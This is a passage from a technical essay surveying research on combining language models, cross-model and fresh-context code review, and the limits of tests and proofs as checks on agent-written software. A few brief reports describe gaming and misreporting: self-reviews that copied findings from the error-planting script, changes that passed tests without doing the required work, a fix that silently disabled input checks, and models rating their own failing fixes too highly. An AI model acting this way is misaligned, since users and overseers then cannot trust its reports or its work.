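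Copies can agree even more closely. Bradley also asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, shuffling the options every time and leaving out the passages, so the model had to guess. On three of the nine, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

### Separating variety from accuracy

The earlier formula for two checkers that miss a fault together assumed that both had the same error rate. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, it becomes

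P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Choosing a less similar partner reduces r, but if the partner is also less accurate, p₂ rises and both terms can grow. As before, two copies that each miss 10% of faults, with r = 0.5, together miss 5.5%. Replacing one copy with an equally accurate model for which r = 0.3 lowers this to 3.7%. If the new model instead misses 20% of faults, with r still 0.3, the pair misses 5.6%, slightly more than the two copies.

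Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to measure the benefit of using different models. They studied 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, that judged whether claims were true. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. For this comparison, they counted how often the probes for two models both accepted a false claim, rather than using the models' written answers.

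With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. One reason is that two of the five families contributed a single model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Without them, mixing families lowered the share by about one percentage point with the first type of probe and did not lower it with the second.

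Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families. Models in the same family still differ in size and often in training, so two copies of one model would probably have a higher correlation than 0.36, and there would be more to gain from replacing one of them.

### The questions that every model fails

Correlations between pairs also leave out something that matters once a group has three or more members. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions, and compare two possible patterns of mistakes:

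| Question | Wrong in pattern 1 | Wrong in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both patterns, each of the three models gets two of the four questions wrong and each pair shares exactly one mistake, so the error rates and pairwise correlations are identical. In pattern 1, at least one model answers each question correctly, so a perfect judge choosing among their answers could get all four right. In pattern 2, all three models fail on question 1, so even a perfect judge gets only three right. A majority vote, however, does better in pattern 2, where it gets one question wrong, than in pattern 1, where it gets three wrong.

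In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) uses β for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time, whether by voting, choosing a model for each question or passing hard questions to a stronger model. Chen measured this limit with up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

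| Task | Models | All models wrong | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 84.6% | 100% |

In mathematics, the observed all-wrong rate (β) was 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Only a few questions were answered wrongly by every model, so the exact ratio is uncertain, and newer models would probably solve some of them.

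The perfect ceiling in science comes from the multiple-choice format. With enough models, one will probably pick the right option, if only by guessing. When Chen asked 79 of the same questions without the options, all the models failed on the same ten (12.7%). Writing software is closer to the open-ended format, because the agent has no short list of programs to choose from. But the ceiling doesn't apply to a coding agent that runs and revises its program, because it can reach an answer that no member of the group gave at first.

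A group's high potential accuracy is useful only if something can recognize the right answer. Chen tried four ways of choosing the best of 15 models for each question, and none achieved more than a small fraction of the possible gain. In one, GPT-5-mini was given a description of every model's strengths, and it sent every question to the model with the best overall score.

Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the majority vote scored 2 percentage points lower than the best member on an easier mix of questions and 10 points lower on a harder test, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one.

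### A panel of nine judges

People also use mixed groups of models as panels, for example to grade other models' output. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

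The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula for the effective number of votes makes the panel of nine equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best judge. The panel did worse than the best judge on two similar sets of questions, by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

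Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between them. It was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 on average for models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same questions. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the full panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, because Gemini's vote mostly duplicated those of other judges. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

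Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences on which people also disagreed. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people gave the same label, the panel was equivalent to 2.7 independent votes, which is better but still far from nine. The study did not include a panel of nine copies of one model, so it shows how far a mixed panel falls short of independence, but not how much better it is than a same-model panel.

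### A different model or another run of the best one?

A fair test of mixing models compares a mixed group with the same number of runs of the best model. Early work on this question used *Mixture-of-Agents*, a method in which several models each answer a prompt and another model, the aggregator, writes a final answer based on theirs. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that several different models consistently gave better results.

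Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, challenged this by replacing the six models with six answers from the best of them. On the benchmark they used, the score is how often GPT-4 prefers a response to a reference response. Alone, the best model scored 53.1% and the weakest 25.4%. The mixed group scored 59.1%, and the group of copies of the best model scored 65.7%.

The weak members explain much of this. Across more than 70 groups on each of three tests, Li and colleagues found that the members' quality and variety both improved the final answer, but quality had the larger effect. In mathematics, an increase of one standard deviation in the members' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 4.7 points, and the same increase in variety with a gain of 2.8.

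They also tried two models of nearly equal accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, on a test of general knowledge:

| Source of the six answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Six from Llama | 71.3% |
| Six from Qwen | 69.0% |
| Three from each | 70.7% |

The mixed group scored 0.6 points above the average of the two same-model groups, so variety had some value, but the group of Llama copies scored higher than the mixed group. Another trial combined 30 answers from Qwen and then added a second model. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding a model 5 points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5.

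Chen found a clearer advantage for mixing models on a harder test, where six newer models scored between 74% and 86.5%. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 for answers from different models. Three copies therefore gave about 1.2 effective votes, and three different models gave about 1.6. Groups of three different models beat three runs of the best model by an average of 2.7 points, and by 1 to 5 points in each of the 60 ways Chen divided the data. On competition mathematics, where different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant.

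These results are more consistent than they seem. In both studies, variety added a few points, and whether the mixed group won depended on how much accuracy it lost by including weaker models. Li and colleagues grouped a model that won 25% of comparisons with one that won 53%, whereas Chen chose models of similar quality.

An experiment with current models supports this reading. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* compared an older group (Solar Mini 4, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) with a stronger one (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5). In this October 2026 study by Kim, who was not involved in the leaderboard study, the same aggregator answered 200 questions in four ways:

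| What the aggregator saw | Older group | Stronger group |
|---|---|---|
| No other answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One member's answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One member's answer, repeated three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three members' answers | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The aggregator did worse with three answers from the older group than it did alone. Switching to the stronger group raised accuracy by 20.5 points. In either group, showing the aggregator three members' answers instead of one answer repeated raised accuracy by about 3 points. The stronger models also had more room to reason, so not all of the 20.5 points came from the change of models. Repeating one answer word for word also differs from asking a copy again, because a second attempt might correct a chance error.

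For strong models, however, asking again often adds little. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) took up to 20 answers from Gemini 2.5 models and used the most common one. Accuracy rose by 0.4% on questions that require combining facts and by 1.6% on competition mathematics, while the cost grew almost in proportion to the number of answers. When a model makes few chance errors, a vote among its copies has little to correct, and adding a different model may be the only way to gain much from voting.

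### Picking the right answer from a varied group

*When Agents Disagree* (2026) gives another explanation for the conflicting results on mixing. According to this paper, mixing models helps only if the final step is good enough at identifying the best answer. Otherwise, the extra variety mostly gives the group more wrong answers to choose from. The final step also mattered in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, where an aggregator that wrote a new answer did significantly better than one that picked one of the existing answers.

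The benefit of combining models can depend greatly on how their answers are chosen. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) had ten small open models from five families write programs and fix bugs. Together, the ten could solve up to 83% more problems than the best of them, counting a problem as solved if any model solved it. Choosing the programs that most resembled the others did badly because the models often produced the same wrong solution, which the researchers call the "popularity trap". Choosing a small set of programs that differed from each other captured up to 95% of that potential.

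This result is much more favorable to mixed groups than the voting results, but it measures something different, because the method keeps several programs per problem and someone still has to run tests to find the one that works. The models were also small, with at most 16 billion parameters, and each failed on many problems that others could solve. One strong model might have solved most of those alone. Still, a wrong program from a weak member does little harm when a test can reject it, whereas in a vote it counts as much as a right one.

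A team can also use different models without voting, by assigning each type of task to the model that does it best. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 14 models answered 294 questions of seven types in Korean, English and Hindi. The best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69. Assigning one model to each type of question in advance raised the score to 262 and lowered the cost to $3.33. The researchers chose the assignments using the same 294 questions, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller. Such a team benefits from its models' different strengths even if their errors are highly correlated, but each part of the work is still exposed to all the blind spots of the model that did it.

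## Review by a copy, by another model and by outside checks

A team that runs on one model can still review each part before using it. Unlike a voter, a reviewer starts from a finished draft, which it can repair or break. It can differ from the agent that wrote the draft in three ways: it can have a fresh context, without the conversation in which the author made its decisions; it can run on a different model, with its own blind spots; and it can have new information, such as a test result or the manual of an outside service. Many experiments change two of these at once, so their effects are easy to confuse.

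### Claude and GPT-5.5 as writers and reviewers

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer received only the problem and the draft, so a model that reviewed its own work was in effect a copy with a fresh context. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a complete program, either the draft or a corrected version. Hidden tests checked whether that program was correct.

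| Writer | Reviewer | Passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 71.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | none | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

A copy can be a useful reviewer. GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failing drafts, so most of those failures were not blind spots that the reviewing copy shared. One fix, however, only removed formatting marks that had kept the test software from reading the program. Claude gained nothing overall from reviewing its own drafts. Xiang and colleagues suspect that Claude already checks its work more thoroughly while writing, because it took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5.

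GPT-5.5's larger gain with Claude as reviewer doesn't show that a different model makes a better reviewer, because Claude was also the stronger programmer and could have ignored the draft and solved the problem itself. With Claude reviewing, 104 of GPT-5.5's programs passed, and each problem cost $0.44. When Claude wrote the programs itself, 106 passed, and each problem cost $0.23. When GPT-5.5, the weaker programmer, reviewed Claude's drafts, the pass rate fell. In both cases, changing the reviewer changed its skill as well as its similarity to the writer.

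The earlier formula for the advantage of copies over mixed pairs can partly separate the two. Applied to the four reviewed arrangements, it gives

(91.4 + 84.5)/2 − (82.8 + 89.7)/2 = 1.7 percentage points,

or two problems out of 116, in favor of copies. As before, differences in skill cancel out, but only if the effects of writing and reviewing simply add up. They may not, because Claude's drafts left so little to improve. A gap of two problems is also well within chance. Still, it gives no sign that a reviewer does better just by being different. Reviewers from the other model fixed more drafts in total than copies did (29 compared with 24), but they broke twice as many (18 compared with 9).

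GPT-5.5 caused 13 of those 18 breakages. In one, it replaced a working method for finding the median of a moving window of numbers with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether the draft needs any change at all. A reviewer that could run tests might also have noticed that the original worked. The experiment covered short, single-file programs, so there were no interfaces between different agents' parts to review.

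### How many errors two reviewers find

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) counted errors found rather than programs fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in total. The reviewers were Claude in new sessions, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. The table shows how many errors two reviews found combined when each reviewer received only the artifact. The second comparison leaves out one artifact because a GPT-5.4 session failed on it.

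| Two reviews by | On all 30 artifacts | On 29 artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) | – |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | – | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair's lead over two Claude reviews is statistically significant, but its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews is not. This comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reviewer skill from the effect of using different models. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews together, so much of the mixed pair's lead over the Claude pair may come from including a reviewer that finds more errors.

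Song measured the reviews' similarity by their *Jaccard overlap*, the number of errors that both reviews found divided by the number that at least one found. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, so their overlap was 35/85, or 41%. Across all runs, the overlap was 52–62% for two sessions of one model and 37–46% for Claude paired with GPT-5.4 or the smaller Gemini model. This fits the idea that different models have different blind spots. But overlap also falls when one review finds fewer errors. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and even if the first run had found every error the second did, their overlap would have been only 37/56, or 66%.

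The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, they would have had about 54 in common (94 × 86/150), but they had 65. The correlation between their misses was about 0.3, within the range that other studies found for different models answering questions.

The results for each type of artifact are more relevant to software than the total. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that match a planted error. On the code modules, Claude's fresh reviews scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4's scored at most 37.2%. On tutorials, every reviewer from another company scored higher than Claude. Song didn't test these differences for statistical significance.

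There are serious gaps in the records. The Claude reviews exist only as files that another Claude session transcribed, without the original output. Song excluded one run of self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and also excluded 14 failed sessions of the other models. A program matched findings to planted errors by line number and keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand. The keywords were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Any such misses would have lowered the all-Claude pair's score more than the mixed pair's.

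Song at least measured how much two sessions of one model differ, which *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) did not. In that study, models from two families reviewed the same code change, and each found problems that the other missed. The paper warns against attributing this to the difference between families, because nobody ran either family twice, and two runs of one model might have differed just as much.

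### What a fresh context changes

A model can rate its own work too generously when it reviews that work in the conversation where it wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write fixes for real software bugs and rate them for correctness from 0 to 10. In a fresh conversation, the models rated a fix that passed the tests above one that failed in about 99% of random pairs. The figure fell to 92% when they gave the rating in the next turn after writing the fix, and to 89% when they gave it in the same reply. Ratings rose most for the failing fixes. Telling a model that it had written the fix had little effect, so the bias depends on the form of the conversation.

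A fresh context doesn't remove every kind of *self-preference*, the tendency of a model to favor its own output. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, without any indication of which model had written them. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than the other models' errors, even after the analysis accounted for some judges being more lenient and some models making more convincing mistakes. Starting a new conversation can remove bias that comes from the context showing that the model wrote the answer, but it doesn't remove this bias, because a copy has the same weights. The bias may be larger or smaller for code.

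Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured what such leniency costs. In their setup, one model answers a question repeatedly until a second model accepts an answer. With unlimited attempts, the benefit is

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and its checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 76 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 90% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 10 points. If the checker instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers, 83% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 3 points.

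Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of questions covering logic, mathematics and general knowledge. The gain from checking was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families. It also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Better problem solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from others. Besides self-preference, a possible explanation is that a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be on hard questions, where any checker would struggle. Lu and colleagues also point out that some models already check themselves while solving, as Qwen3 did in 96% of its answers, which leaves fewer mistakes for a second check to find.

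These findings favor a different model, but a fresh copy did better in an experiment with code. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small online services from written specifications and write its own tests for them. A second copy with a fresh context then wrote further tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. In a separate arrangement, GPT-5.5 did the same. The researchers compared the tests by running them on versions of the services with 46 deliberately inserted faults, and repeated everything five times.

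| Who wrote the tests | Inserted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The copy that built the service | 85.1% |
| A fresh copy, from the specification alone | 90.6% |
| A fresh copy, from the specification and then the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification and then the code | 85.1% |

The builder tended to implement subtle rules correctly but not test them. One service used *idempotency keys*, labels that let a payment service recognize a repeated request and avoid charging twice. The specification tied each key to a user, and the builder implemented this correctly in every run. But its tests never caught an inserted fault that tied each key to a login session instead, while the fresh copy's tests sometimes did.

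The builder's programs were correct in every run, so the experiment measured gaps in its tests, not its ability to find its own mistakes. The fresh copy also put in extra work, and it received altered versions of the program that its first tests had failed to reject. Asking the builder for a second round of tests in its old conversation would have made the comparison fairer. Sion and April note that they can't separate the effect of GPT-5.5's different training from the effect of its skill. GPT-5.5 also used about half as many tokens as the fresh Claude copy.

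Song found almost no benefit from a fresh context. Claude scored 28.6% in new sessions and 27.1% in the sessions that had written the artifacts, and the difference was not significant. A fresh context is still the easiest of the three remedies, since a user only has to start another session. The evidence for using a different model is mixed because the other model often differs in skill as well.

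### Tests by the author of the code

Running a test produces a result that nobody can get by rereading the code. But when the model that wrote the program also writes the expected result, both can contain the same mistake, as in the payment program.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and left out those whose faults were easy to find. Tests that a model wrote from the task description in a fresh conversation exposed about 25% of the faults. Tests written when the faulty program was already in the conversation as the model's earlier answer exposed about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step or to question its own tests did not close the gap.

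Tests written with either method ran more than 95% of the program's lines on average, and those written after the code were not obviously shorter or less thorough. When models could see the program, their tests often used more of the inputs on which it failed, but with the wrong expected result. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains that common quality measures don't reveal this because a test with a wrong expected result passes on the faulty code and counts toward coverage.

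*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) provides evidence that models write tests confirming a bug because they treat any code they are given as correct, rather than because they repeat their own misconceptions. The study used 318 functions from open-source Java projects, each with a real bug and the developers' later fix. Eleven models wrote tests from either the buggy or the fixed version, and the researchers ran every test on both. A test confirmed the bug if it passed only on the buggy code, and exposed it if it passed only on the fixed code.

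| What the model received | Tests that confirm the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| A description derived from the buggy code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| That description and the buggy code | 3.80% | 3.17% |

One of the functions compares two pieces of text and should treat "abc" as equal to the same letters stored in another kind of object. The buggy version treated them as different, and a model given that version wrote a test that required them to be different.

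The models had not written these bugs, so a preference for their own work can't explain the result. A different model that reads the faulty code before writing tests would probably be misled too. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from fixed code also wrote the most bug-confirming tests from buggy code. The third row of the table shows a partial remedy, in which a model first described what the function was supposed to do and the tests were then written from this description alone. Adding the code back removed nearly all the benefit.

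A team of copies can easily have one agent write the tests from the specification before it sees any code. This prevents the code from influencing the tests, but it doesn't remove blind spots. Even with only the task description, the models in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues missed three-quarters of the faults. They may have missed some because they misread the task in the same way as the program's author, and others because they didn't think of the right input. Having a different model write the tests would help separate these causes, but the study doesn't report such a comparison.

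### Running code and reading it

Coding agents usually run their programs many times while they work. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps on 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with official tests. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 64% of the bugs when it could run code freely and 63% when it could run neither the project nor its tests. Running code more than doubled the number of tokens used.

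The likely reason is that the agents had no outside source for the expected results. Between 81% and 100% of the failed repairs by Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had passed the agents' own checks before failing the official tests. SWE-bench is public, so the models may also have known some of the fixes from training. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the comparison with an older open model, which fixed 10% of the bugs either way. That supports their conclusion, but the comparison isn't very informative because the model fixed so few bugs.

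Models can also find many bugs in short programs without running them. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models from different companies judge whether programs met their requirements. The models accepted only 1.0% of the buggy programs, but they rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, or 5.9% when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix. If 10 of 100 programs were buggy, models given the longer prompt would reject nearly all ten and about five of the 90 correct ones, so about a third of the rejections would be false alarms. The bugs came from existing test collections, so the figures don't show how often a model overlooks its own mistakes.

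Official test results are more useful to reviewers than the agents' own. Farrag describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which five of six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable code changes once they had the official results, and two then judged every change correctly. But official results largely settle whether a change is correct, and a team building something new doesn't have them until someone writes tests that reflect what the program is for.

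### Faults in the checks themselves

An outside check can be wrong where a model is right. Tests are also programs, and an error in one can hide many errors in the code it checks. In one collection that Farrag examined, the released software defined its tests but never ran them, so a faulty program could not fail. Farrag replaced these with the strongest public tests available, but 79 programs that passed still had defects. The defects came to light because the model reviewers had rejected programs labeled as correct.

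*TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system that AI wrote and built with a compiler also written by AI. Twelve of the project's recorded defects were in the checks. One test stored values in a list and read them back, and it kept passing even though the compiler calculated positions in the list incorrectly. For example, if the faulty formula gave the seventh position for the third value both when storing it and when reading it back, the program would still find the right number.

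In Sion and April's experiment, some checks had the opposite problem and rejected correct work. Their software ran some tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program, including the reference version. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they first counted as invalid. One of the builders had identified the cause during the experiment and refused to change its correct code. After the researchers corrected the error, the fresh copy's tests would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, whereas GPT-5.5's would have blocked none. A team that must satisfy every test from a reviewer could waste time on false alarms, so the builder needs some way to dispute a test.

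### Human reviewers

People can bring information that no agent has, such as what a customer meant by an unclear request. They can also notice that a test is missing. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), two doctoral students separately inspected model-written changes to open-source projects and agreed on every change they assessed. Some changes had passed all the tests without making the required fix or adding the feature, in cases where the projects' developers had not added a test for that change.

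In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), developers gave their own accounts of working with AI. They described three kinds of fault in programs that had worked when demonstrated: out-of-date packages, a fix that silently turned off checks on users' input, and an interface failure in which a program's server didn't match the part users see. Only people who had set aside time to read the code caught these faults. We can't tell from such accounts how many faults the same people missed.

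No controlled study appears to have measured how often people catch errors in agents' changes, or whether they miss the same errors as models do. The students in the Knight–Leveson experiment shared several mistakes, so a person's misses are unlikely to be independent of a model's, especially since models learn from code written by people. Sion and April argue that people can't read code as fast as agents produce it, and propose that people instead approve a list of what the program must demonstrably do, then examine the evidence for each item. In their experiment, the sessions that wrote tests from the specification also raised questions about it, such as whether an empty idempotency key is valid, which a person can answer before anyone builds on a guess.

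### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a formal proof by fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms used, unless the checker has a bug. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many copies of a model found a wrong step convincing, so the check is free of the model's blind spots on the single question of whether the statement follows.

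The statement being proved may still be the wrong one. Suppose an agent has to prove that its program sorts invoices by date, and it states this as "no invoice in the output comes before an older one." A program that deletes every invoice would satisfy that statement, so the agent should also have required the output to contain exactly the same invoices as the input. A proof can also be worthless if its assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction.

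Sion and April use a scheme by the computer scientists Zave and Jackson that shows where a proof about software can go wrong. Let R be what people need, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the outside world and P the program. Correct software requires that

S and W together imply R, and P satisfies S.

In the payment program, R is that customers pay the listed price. Suppose S requires the program to send Stripe the price in dollars, and W is the assumption that Stripe reads amounts in dollars. Both conditions then hold, and a proof checker could confirm them. But W is false because Stripe uses cents, and no proof about the program can establish how Stripe behaves.

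When a copy of the model writes the specification, the blind spot can move from the program into S or W. A person can check the statement more easily in some fields than in others. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians know exactly what it should say. A specification for billing software may run to many pages, and reading it is another review, with the same difficulties as reviewing code.

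### Checks that reach across an interface

Most of these checks can be applied to one part of a program or to the whole, and for interface failures this choice matters more than who does the checking. Applied to the payment program, they would work roughly as follows:

| Check | Both halves make 2100 a leap year | One half uses cents, the other dollars | Both halves use dollars, Stripe uses cents |
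|---|---|---|---|
| Each author's tests of its own half | Misses it | Miss it | Miss it |
| Another copy reads one half | May catch it | Misses it | May catch it |
| A different model reads one half | May catch it | Misses it | May catch it |
| Any reviewer reads both halves | May catch it | Likely to catch it | May catch it |
| Comparison with a correct calendar | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
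| Running both halves and checking the bill | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| A test payment through Stripe | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Proof that each half meets its specification | Only if the specification has the right rule | Only if both specifications require the same unit | Only if the specification requires cents |

In the middle column, neither half is wrong by itself, so even an excellent reviewer from another company can't find the fault by reading only one. A copy that reads both has a good chance, because spotting the fault takes no unusual insight once both halves are available. In the last column, the program is consistent throughout and the other side of the interface belongs to someone else, so the most reliable remedy is new information from Stripe's documentation or from Stripe itself.

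*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. A project had code for sending payments through a company called Finix, and an emulator that imitated Finix's service for testing. The same author and related models had produced both. The code included a procedure for recovering when a payment request was accidentally sent twice, and it worked with the emulator. But when the researchers sent a repeated request to Finix's own test service, the reply lacked a field that both the code and the emulator expected, so the recovery procedure would never have started with the real service. An ordinary test payment would not have revealed this fault, which appears only when someone repeats a request.
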